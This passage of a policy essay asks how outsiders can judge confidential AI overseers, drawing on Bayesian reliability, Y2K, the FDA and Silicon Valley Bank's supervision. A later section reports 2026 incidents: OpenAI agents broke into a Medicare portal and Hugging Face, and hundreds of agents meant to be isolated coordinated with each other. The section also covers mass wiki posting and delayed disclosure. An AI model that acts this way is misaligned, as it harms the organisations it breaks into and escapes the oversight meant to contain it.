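The first calculation requires a full set of starting beliefs, which the member of parliament may be unable to defend. Conservative Bayesian inference was a response to this difficulty. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) give an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. As Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the assessor states only the beliefs that strong evidence supports, considers every set of starting beliefs consistent with them, updates each set on the record, and reports the worst result.

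Suppose the member of parliament will commit only to a 50 per cent chance that the yearly risk is at most 1 per cent. After ten clean years, they can be about 52.5 per cent confident, in the worst case, that the risk is at most 2 per cent. The worst case involves the same two risks as before: exactly 1 per cent if they are right and just above 2 per cent if they are wrong. Their worst-case confidence that the risk is at most 1 per cent stays at 50 per cent however long the record gets, because the true risk might be above 1 per cent by too little for any record to reveal.

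Treating years as independent also makes a clean record look better than it is. If the same attackers are uninterested in AI for a decade, the ten clean years share a cause and are closer to a single observation. If they counted as only two independent years, they would raise a 50 per cent belief to 50.5 per cent instead of 52.5. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected conservative conclusions.

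*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when other evidence is weak and test results may be correlated, the most cautious assessor can become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate. Such an assessor interprets the successes as a sign that the system is not quite good enough. Few people would judge an overseer's record so harshly, but the result shows that the meaning of "no failures so far" depends on what we assume about how the years are related.

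### Other explanations for a clean record

Even a record long enough to prove that the risk was low would not show what kept it low. The calculation compared two worlds that differed only in whether the overseer was effective, but in practice an outsider also has to consider luck, the developers' own safeguards and the possibility that the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

The calculation already accounts for luck, which is enough to give most idle overseers a clean decade. Now suppose that developers' safeguards stop nine in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, with or without the overseer. The yearly risks would fall to 0.1 per cent with an effective overseer and 0.2 per cent with an idle one. Ten clean years would then raise a 50 per cent belief in the overseer to only 50.25 per cent, as a single clean year did at the original risks. The overseer might still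 deserve some of the credit if developers maintain their safeguards because they expect a review, but to establish that, an outsider would have to know what developers would have done without one.

A clean record is also weaker evidence for the overseer if the models may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that they were, and that otherwise the annual risk is 1 per cent with an effective overseer and 2 per cent with an ineffective one. Ten clean years should then raise a 50 per cent belief that the overseer is effective to 51.2 per cent, but raise the belief that the models were too weak from 50 to 53.7 per cent. To rule out weak models as the explanation, a director would need test results showing that the models were dangerous, which a confidential overseer may have but cannot easily show.

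Even when an overseer finds a danger and the developer fixes it, it is hard to show that the overseer prevented harm. Research on self-driving cars shows why. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can overrule the car's planned movement. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, because braking changed what followed. To judge whether it was, someone has to use data from before the intervention to reconstruct what the car and other road users would have done without it. Salako and Muhammad note that such a reconstruction depends on the model behind it and may not be definitive.

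An AI overseer would face a harder version of the same task. Its staff could keep the original model and demonstrate the danger again, but they would also have to estimate whether anyone would have found that danger and used it. Engineers can check their reconstructions against similar traffic that cars meet thousands of times a day, but nobody has a comparable record of attempts to cause a catastrophe with AI.

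Outsiders would also need to know which kinds of mistakes an overseer makes. The car's monitor can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should, and an overseer can delay a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. Salako and Muhammad found that records that count failures without separating them by kind can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. De Mooy's proposed yearly statistics would be even less detailed, because they would not distinguish correct decisions from mistakes.

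### Why past years may not apply to new models

This section has so far treated the yearly risk as constant. But developers replace their models so often that a ten-year record would cover a long series of different systems, most of them obsolete. Littlewood and Strigini warn that predicting from past failures works only if the future resembles the period people observed. They add that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired software for a long time without failure.

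Discarding the whole record after every change would also be wasteful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much of it an assessor can keep in a favourable case, where the same self-driving car operates in the same city, first in autumn and winter and then in spring and summer. Weather and traffic data make the assessor 90 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe in the second period. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the first period can replace only about 120 from the second. Adding more old scenarios helps less and less, because the assessor's confidence in the comparison limits how much the old evidence can contribute.

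An overseer's record would probably transfer less well. The car's software stayed the same and the assessor had good reason to expect easier conditions, whereas a new AI model is a different system and often a more capable one. More capable models may be safer in some respects, but anyone who relies on the old record has to argue that the new risk is no higher. Years without a catastrophe before such a model arrives may therefore be little evidence of whether the overseer can handle it.

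*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how aviation regulators can build up evidence about an aircraft type while it is in service. They could never gather enough test flights to predict its whole working life, but they can initially ask for enough confidence to cover the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, the experience supports another six months with more aircraft, and so on. A developer could release an AI model in similar stages, but the same model would have to stay in service long enough for each stage to support the next. If a new model replaces it after a few weeks, much of the accumulated evidence no longer applies.

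Growing danger could also make a year without a catastrophe stronger evidence that the overseer is effective. If more capable models raised the yearly risk under an idle overseer from 2 to 10 per cent, and an effective one could still hold it at 1 per cent, each such year would provide about nine times as much evidence as before. The public would learn faster, but only by living through years in which an idle overseer would leave them in far more danger.

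### Catastrophes that leave no survivors

Human extinction, unlike most catastrophes, would leave no one to record it. Writing mainly about natural hazards, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this biases estimates of risk based on history. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Only one in eleven of the histories that leave survivors includes an eruption, so survivors would tend to underestimate the danger. *Anthropic Shadow* concludes that estimates from the historical record deserve no confidence for events that would certainly kill everyone.

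Thomas disagrees. He accepts that survivors should expect to find fewer past eruptions than the true risk would suggest, but argues that their survival is itself evidence that the risk is low, and that the two effects cancel out. He imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would exist whatever happened on Earth. The Martian can treat the absence of a fatal eruption as ordinary evidence of low risk. Thomas argues that people on Earth have essentially the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion, even though they could never have observed a fatal eruption in their own past.

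Whether Thomas or the opposing view is right makes little difference to how we should judge an AI overseer. Suppose the yearly extinction risk is 1 per cent under a good overseer and 2 per cent under a bad one. On Thomas's view, ten years without extinction would raise a 50 per cent belief that the overseer is good to 52.5 per cent, while on the opposing view it would stay at 50. On either view, if the overseer failed to prevent extinction, nobody would be left to lower their opinion of it or replace it.

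## Why does prevention earn less credit than failure earns blame?

People can see a failure, but they usually can't see that one was prevented. Some of the resulting imbalance between credit and blame is reasonable, because one catastrophe is stronger evidence about an overseer than one quiet year. But people who work in secret or preventive jobs have long complained that the imbalance is larger than this difference in evidence justifies.

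In November 1961 President John F. Kennedy told staff at CIA headquarters, "Your successes are unheralded—your failures are trumpeted." The agency's director, Allen Dulles, had lost his job over the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba earlier that year. In January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy wrote to Dulles's successor that the continued peace was a partial measure of the intelligence agencies' contribution. Kennedy could judge this success because he had received the agencies' reports during the crisis and knew how he had used them, while the public could see only that peace had held.

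Howard Davies, who took over banking supervision in the United Kingdom in 1995, recalls in a Project Syndicate column that a colleague at the Bank of England warned him the job would be thankless. Newspapers don't report that every London bank was safe that week, but when a bank gets into trouble, people almost always call it a failure of supervision. Elizabeth McCaul (2025), a former member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, compares supervisors in *Supervisors on Supervision* to goalkeepers whose saves go unnoticed. If anything, the comparison understates her point, since a football crowd can at least watch a save. Davies and McCaul are both former supervisors, so their impression that supervisors get little thanks is worth checking against how the public behaves.

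### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each election with how the president's party did there. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training.

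Some counties flood more often than others, and some always vote for the same party. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself over time and removed swings that affected every county in the same year. They also controlled for disaster damage and for the party's previous vote in the county.

Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per resident, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or about one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

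Voters ignored preparedness spending even though Healy and Malhotra found that it was very good value. A 1 per cent increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar. When they included the benefits in later years, assuming an interest rate of 4 per cent and that the protection loses 6 per cent of its value each year, the total rose to about $15 for each dollar. This figure is an average, and the next dollar would save less if the government already funds the most urgent projects.

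Voters may give prevention little credit because they can't see the damage it prevents, but Healy and Malhotra's study does not establish this. Voters gave no more credit for large preparedness projects, which they were presumably more likely to notice, or for projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The study had no measure of media coverage. Who received the money did matter, since relief paid directly to individuals won votes while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show reliably whether voters would reward prevention that benefited them personally. On either explanation, an AI overseer is badly placed to earn credit, because its work is hard to see and it doesn't pay money to individuals.

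The study is much weaker evidence about blame. Disaster damage did not significantly reduce the vote for the president's party, although Healy and Malhotra cite other work in which voters punished incumbents for droughts and floods. They also discuss Hurricane Katrina. The government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast after the 2005 storm, yet the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the mishandled early response better than the money, but many other things also affected those elections.

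### How the millennium bug came to look like a false alarm

Successful prevention can also look like a mistake afterwards. In the 1990s many computer systems stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion finding and fixing these errors, and 1 January 2000 passed with little disruption. In a survey that year of 1,750 IT professionals and consumers, 63 per cent said the problem had been mostly hype.

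Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, argues that the repairs worked. Engineers could find many errors in advance by setting a system's clock forward. When staff at a Swedish nuclear plant tried this in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. The British defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. Engineers missed some errors. A laboratory system used by nine hospitals got women's dates of birth wrong from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results from Down's syndrome screening. Thomas had led the consulting firm Deloitte's work on the bug, so he was defending his own record, but he accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat.

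The economist John Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on the Y2K bug was wasted. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither suffered serious failures. He adds that this was foreseeable, because the consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, and he knew of no critical system that failed that year. He thinks the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was therefore also zero, and that most organisations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. Quiggin also had a record to defend, since he had said much the same in public before 2000.

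According to ERP Today's *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?*, the security engineer Ross Anderson had similarly concluded from his department's experiments in December 1999 that the world would not have been much worse off if nobody had done anything about the bug.

Defenders of the Y2K repairs offered two explanations for why countries that did little to prepare had little disruption. The research firm IDC had estimated that hype cost $70 billion. The head of New Zealand's readiness commission objected that IDC was relying on places such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers, Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. An article in The Conversation adds that software suppliers distributed their repairs worldwide, which protected people who had not prepared. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem declared the crisis averted in *Y2K Aftermath*,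 but it still found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

The repairs probably prevented some serious failures in critical systems, while much of the checking elsewhere achieved little. No one knows how much of the money went to each. The Senate committee's report avoided the question, and Slate later found that no government, company or university had looked into it since. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

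An AI overseer would find its work harder to defend than the engineers who fixed the millennium bug did. Those engineers knew the date of the danger, could produce a failure by changing a clock, and were mostly free to tell people what they had found. Comparing countries would not show whether the overseer's work was needed, because fixing a model that is used worldwide also protects countries with no overseer. A reputation for false alarms can also spread to other experts. According to The Conversation, people who deny climate change or oppose vaccination often cite the millennium bug as a reason not to trust experts.

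### Doing what the public can see

An overseer that wants to keep its budget and powers has a reason to do work that people will notice. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models this problem with voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. The government divides its resources between measures that voters can observe, such as airport screening, and general measures that they cannot, such as infiltrating a terrorist group. Each observable measure is aimed at one kind of attack.

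Voters in the model know that the government may not share their priorities. If they rewarded it for hidden work, it could claim to have done that work and spend the money on something else, so they judge it by what they can see. The government then spends more on visible measures than is best for voters, even if everyone acts sensibly. Terrorists make this worse by switching to targets that the visible measures do not protect.

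Suppose a testing institute can either publish a safety score for every new model or spend six months inside one developer's laboratory looking for a weakness that all the developer's models share. The scores would be easier to show to parliament, even if the laboratory work prevented more harm. An overseer that is not allowed to publish scores has even fewer ways to show that it is active. It can still announce restrictions, delay a well-known product or issue a warning, so the pressure to be seen working would push it towards those actions.

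Public pressure can backfire even when everyone wants the same thing. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* models a government, a minority community and a voter who all want to prevent terrorism and have the same information. If the voter cares more about prevention, the government increases the measures it directly controls. The community then cooperates less, and security may fall. A voluntary AI overseer similarly depends on developers' cooperation. If it responded to public pressure by restricting models based on what their developers had disclosed, developers would have a reason to disclose less.

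Fear of blame may also lead officials to work on the wrong dangers. Boing Boing's *Probability neglect* (2011) describes research arguing that officials who plan against terrorism worry more about voters punishing them for an attack than about which attacks are probable. An AI overseer with the same worry might focus on the catastrophe that would look worst in the newspapers and neglect a more likely one.

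### Avoiding and shifting blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. So they may keep a difficult issue off the agenda or pass the decision to someone else. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood grouped such tactics by whether officials change the story they tell, who is formally responsible, or the procedures they follow.

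A confidential AI overseer could avoid blame in all of these ways. After an incident, it could say that the developer had ignored its advice, and outsiders could not check the claim. It could spread responsibility across several offices, as the American review does. It could also follow a fixed checklist and point to its compliance, even if the checklist had missed the danger. If a failure became public only years later, the officials responsible might have left.

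Davies describes another tactic, issuing occasional warnings of trouble. Regulators can then say that they told everyone if trouble comes, or that their warning prevented it if it doesn't. Journalists rarely go back to check. A warning that a regulator would issue whether or not the danger was real gives the public no information about the danger. An AI overseer that warned about every new model would be protected from blame in the same way, but people could no longer tell which warnings mattered.

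### Why a drug regulator may block too much

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains much of the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by its need to protect its reputation. Doctors can often trace injuries to a harmful drug, and everyone knows the FDA approved it, but patients who would have benefited from a good drug that the agency wrongly refused may never find out. The FDA can also approve a drug later, whereas withdrawing an approval means admitting a mistake. The agency therefore has an incentive to demand more evidence than patients would want.

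Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as needlessly holding back a safe one. An AI overseer that gave full weight to both harms would hold back any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it gave needless delay only a tenth of its proper weight, because few people would notice the delay, that threshold would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

### Why an AI overseer may block too little

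The people who lose from a delayed AI model know about it at once. Developers can estimate what each week costs them, and they have the money and contacts to complain to ministers and the press. They can also argue that a delay helps China, as some American senators have already argued about case-by-case restrictions. New models arrive so quickly that a month's delay may use up much of the time in which a model is the best on the market.

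Drug companies also see delays and lobby against them, and patients sometimes join in. Carpenter (2002) found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease got more press coverage and had wealthier patient groups. But a drug company cannot legally sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, while AI developers can, at least formally, refuse the American and British reviews. An overseer that depends on their consent has to worry about losing access to the next model if it makes a strict decision.

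A wrong clearance may also be harder to trace than a harmful drug. A hospital hit by a cyberattack might never learn which AI model the attackers used. Even if it did, the public might not know that a confidential overseer had examined the model. If the overseer in the calculation above gave full weight to needless delay but only a tenth of the proper weight to the harm from a dangerous release, it would clear any model with up to about a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous, instead of 1 per cent.

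The pressure could reverse after a catastrophe that people traced to an AI model. Healy and Malhotra describe how Katrina briefly made flood protection popular. In 2006 Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, and Congress provided $3.6 billion for levees and similar works. Late that year, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but the wording probably doesn't explain so large a drop. An AI overseer might similarly clear models too easily for years, block too many after a disaster, and then relax again. The public knows too little about existing overseers' decisions to tell whether they are too strict or too lenient.

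### Whether fear of blame keeps overseers alert

Blame can also be useful. The public can't see how hard a confidential overseer works, so the prospect of disgrace after a catastrophe may be one of the few things that keep its staff careful. If people blamed overseers less because the job is thankless, a lazy overseer would benefit as much as a diligent one.

The repairs before 2000 offer some support for this. Auditors warned that they might not approve a company's accounts unless its essential systems were ready, and Visa prepared to fine banks whose card terminals could not handle the new dates. Martyn Thomas concludes that changes to audit standards and regulation make company boards pay attention. But these penalties were for failing to prepare, which auditors and Visa could check before anything went wrong.

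Fear of blame for the catastrophe itself is a weaker incentive. The yearly risks used earlier were 2 per cent with an idle overseer and 1 per cent with an effective one. Over a director's four-year term, the chance of a catastrophe is then about 7.8 per cent with an idle overseer and 3.9 per cent with an effective one. Halving the risk therefore lowers the director's chance of disgrace by only about 4 percentage points, while the developers' anger over a delay is immediate and almost certain.

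Blame would do more good if it fell on careless decisions and spared careful ones that turned out badly. McCaul complains that reviews after a bank failure often focus on symptoms or on shifting blame, with supervisors taking most of it. To do better after an AI catastrophe, investigators would need to know what the overseer had tested, what it had found and what it had told the developer.

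## What happens to legitimacy when failures become known only after the harm?

People can go on trusting an overseer long after it has failed if nobody outside knows about the failure. In the meantime it keeps its sociological legitimacy, but its claim to normative legitimacy has already weakened to the extent that the claim rests on results. Once the failure becomes known, people may trust the overseer too little, because they cannot tell how many similar failures are still hidden.

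Sanctions usually work because the damage that triggers them is limited. A city that sacks the head of its bus company after a bad winter can expect better service the next winter. Suppose the public replaces an AI overseer only after a catastrophe, and the yearly risk of one is 2 per cent with an idle overseer and 1 per cent with an effective one, as before. The idle overseer would last 50 years on average and the effective one 100. If the harm is irreversible, for instance because a pathogen has spread, the new overseer cannot undo it.

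If a failure takes three months to come out, the overseer may have cleared several more models with the same faulty test by then.

### Inspections and complaints

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) why the US Congress seemed to supervise federal agencies so little. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress preferred fire alarms and had not neglected oversight. Patrols take time and often find nothing voters care about, whereas complaints come from people who do care, and legislators get credit for helping them.

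Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators wait for complaints, suits a farmer whose subsidy an agency has wrongly refused. The farmer knows about the refusal and whom to blame, and can complain while the agency can still correct it. Someone harmed by a confidential AI overseer's mistake may have none of these advantages. A hospital, for example, may be unable to trace a cyberattack to a model. The overseer's staff might know of the mistake but have a legal duty to keep quiet. Rival developers would be quick to complain about favouritism, but they cannot see each other's reviews. Legislators would therefore receive no complaints and could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

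Oversight would then have to rely mostly on inspections, but legislators tend to lose interest in them. Loch Johnson, a political scientist who had worked for the Senate committee that investigated the CIA in 1975, described this pattern in his "shock theory" of intelligence oversight. He found that members of Congress mostly made only a token effort until a scandal or failure shocked them. They then investigated intensively, passed reforms and watched the agencies closely for a while, until their attention faded again. His examples of shocks include press reports in 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans, the Iran-Contra affair in 1986 and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

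Banking has a similar history. The legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown said at a book launch, recorded in Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), that Congress repeatedly summons bank supervisors after a crisis, shouts at them for their failures and then passes laws that widen their discretion. Giving a failed overseer more power makes sense if it failed because it had too little. To know whether that was the reason, legislators need to see what it knew and did.

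### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervision is a useful precedent for confidential AI oversight because examiners see a bank's internal records and normally keep their findings secret. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 led the US Federal Reserve to publish some of its findings about the bank.

SVB served mainly technology and life science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested much of the new money in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, about 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

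The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review shows that supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses. In November 2021 they issued six findings about how it managed liquidity, its ability to repay depositors who want their money back. In May 2022 they issued three more about governance and told the bank that its risk management programme was "not effective". That August they downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017. In November, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), a letter to the bank's chief executive, called its simulations of interest rate risk unreliable. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings on safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks had.

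Supervisors did much less to make the bank fix these problems. They still rated its liquidity as satisfactory in August 2022, after issuing the six findings. They had noted weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk in the 2020 and 2021 examinations, but made no formal finding until November 2022. They also spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, which is an informal enforcement agreement. JD Supra notes that this agreement would itself have been nonpublic. The surviving draft is dated 10 March 2023, the day California's regulator closed the bank.

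Depositors reacted much faster. On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Three weeks before the run, Federal Reserve staff had named SVB in a briefing to the Board as an example of a large bank with serious risks. The public could not read the supervisors' findings until 28 April, seven weeks after the bank closed, when the Federal Reserve (2023) published its review along with more than two dozen previously confidential documents.

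The review reached four conclusions:

1. The bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks.
2. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable it had become as it grew.
3. When supervisors did find problems, they did not make sure that the bank fixed them quickly enough.
4. The Federal Reserve had lowered its standards after a 2018 law and encouraged a less assertive style of supervision.

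The review supports the fourth conclusion with interviews in which staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021, staff told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped the agreement because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association for large banks, disputed this diagnosis in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023). He argued that supervisors had been assertive enough but had concentrated on compliance processes instead of the risks that destroyed the bank. He also objected that the review blamed the Federal Reserve's former leaders. Neither account was disinterested, because the institute's members would gain from lighter supervision and the Federal Reserve was judging itself. But the documents were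 public, so outsiders could compare both accounts with what supervisors had written at the time.

Even with the documents, it is hard to say how much blame the supervisors deserve. According to the review, one failure cannot show how much each cause contributed. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. The supervisors' purpose is so general that critics can partly blame poor supervision for almost any bank failure. An AI overseer whose mandate was simply to "prevent catastrophes" would have the same problem after any serious incident.

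The supervisors had a real reason for secrecy, because publishing the findings in 2021 or 2022 might have started the run earlier. An AI overseer may worry that publishing its findings would help attackers, but that risk largely ends once the developer has fixed the weakness or withdrawn the model. After that, the risk no longer justifies keeping the whole file secret.

### Two breaches by OpenAI's agents

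On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent at OpenAI hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent read non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, so the direct harm seems to have been small. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, did not notice the intrusion.

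Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events after the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after searching back through billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September. The public heard on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an investigation, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

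The public therefore knew nothing for about 14 weeks. For almost eight of those weeks, OpenAI had not recorded the breach. It then knew about it for four weeks before telling Services Australia, which had the email for the last two. Officials were thinking about publicity. The agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. An aide to the responsible minister suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute "as we will get asked when they were advised".

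The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, became public much sooner because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Neither the disclosure nor Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published four days later, said whose system it was. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were involved. Later that month, Hugging Face published a 23-page report to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026).

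On 26 August OpenAI published its own report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face probably could not have established this alone, because OpenAI held much of the evidence.

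| Stage | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| First known detection | By 12 August, by OpenAI | Within days, by Hugging Face |
| Victim learns of it | Email on 10 September, read on 11 September | Through its own detection |
| Public learns of it | 24 September | 16 July |
| Public learns whose agents were responsible | 24 September | 21 July |
| Detailed records or outside reports | 23 November | 26 August |

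The two cases show how much the fire alarm depends on the victim learning of the harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If similar breaches elsewhere remain undiscovered, nobody can complain about them.

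### Whose failure it was

An overseer is not always at fault when a developer fails. It deserves blame if it knew about a danger and did too little, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did, or if it missed something a competent examiner would have found. If it had no right to see the system, the fault lies more with the legislators or ministers who set its powers.

The Medicare breach was mainly OpenAI's failure, and partly Services Australia's, because Services Australia did not detect it. The available record does not show that any AI overseer had examined the AI agent beforehand. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach three months later, after the minister's office asked whether anyone had involved the institute. The institute could hardly have prevented the breach, but people might still blame it if they knew only that it existed and that an AI agent had hacked a government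 website.

Sometimes the overseer causes the incident. The UK's AI Security Institute promptly reported that agents in its own tests had acted on the live internet. The institute was running the agents, so it could not pass responsibility to a developer. Prompt disclosure gives outsiders some evidence that the institute will report facts that embarrass it, though disclosure does not excuse the mistake.

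Secrecy makes these cases hard to tell apart, because the developer and the overseer can blame each other and hold back the documents that would settle the matter.

### Disclosure by choice and under pressure

OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, six days after it emailed Services Australia. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Employees can flag possible incidents, and safety staff decide which ones to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, with no fixed timetable for complex ones.

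OpenAI released six incident reports with the framework, but none of them covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests this is because cases that affect outsiders go on the slow track, where OpenAI promises an initial notice "as soon as possible". Some delay is reasonable while a victim repairs its systems, but this policy sets the loosest deadline for the incidents outsiders most need to hear about.

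Outside pressure helped produce the disclosure framework. OpenAI's agents had earlier written about 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki, and outside researchers helped bring this to light, Gizmodo reports. Reuters then reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as similar to misalignment it had already described publicly. A spokesperson denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

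When someone else forces a disclosure, people learn that the organisation had withheld the incident, which gives them reason to suspect that it is withholding others. A voluntary disclosure avoids giving them that reason, but readers still cannot tell how complete it is. OpenAI warned that its six reports should not be read as evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

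Even the Federal Reserve's candour about SVB was discretionary. The *Preface* (2023) to its review justified releasing confidential material by the "exceptional nature" of the events, so the public cannot rely on the Federal Reserve to disclose what supervisors find at the next troubled bank. An AI overseer that publishes only by choice has the same difficulty.

### Rules to set before an incident

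A notification deadline is the simplest rule. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days from becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If a five-day rule had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had become aware of it on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 17 August, 24 days sooner than it did. The rule would not have affected the eight weeks before 12 August. It would also have needed to require notice to the victim, since reports under the EU code go to the AI Office and national authorities.

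OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later told the Australian hearing that it is better to inform victims even with partial information. A rule could therefore require a short first notice, and then a fuller report when the facts are clearer. Governments also need someone ready to receive the first notice, since OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

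In October the leaders of the American task force told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But Stan reports that the task force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Without a deadline, a company has to guess what counts as delay, and officials can decide afterwards whom to blame.

A second rule would require an independent inquiry whenever an incident passes a set threshold. American banking law already has such a rule. If a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must find out why, review the agency's supervision and make any needed recommendations. SVB's failure cost the fund an estimated $16.1 billion. The Federal Reserve OIG's resulting *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth, that the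 handover to a team for larger banks had gone badly, and that examiners should have looked harder at the risk from rising interest rates.

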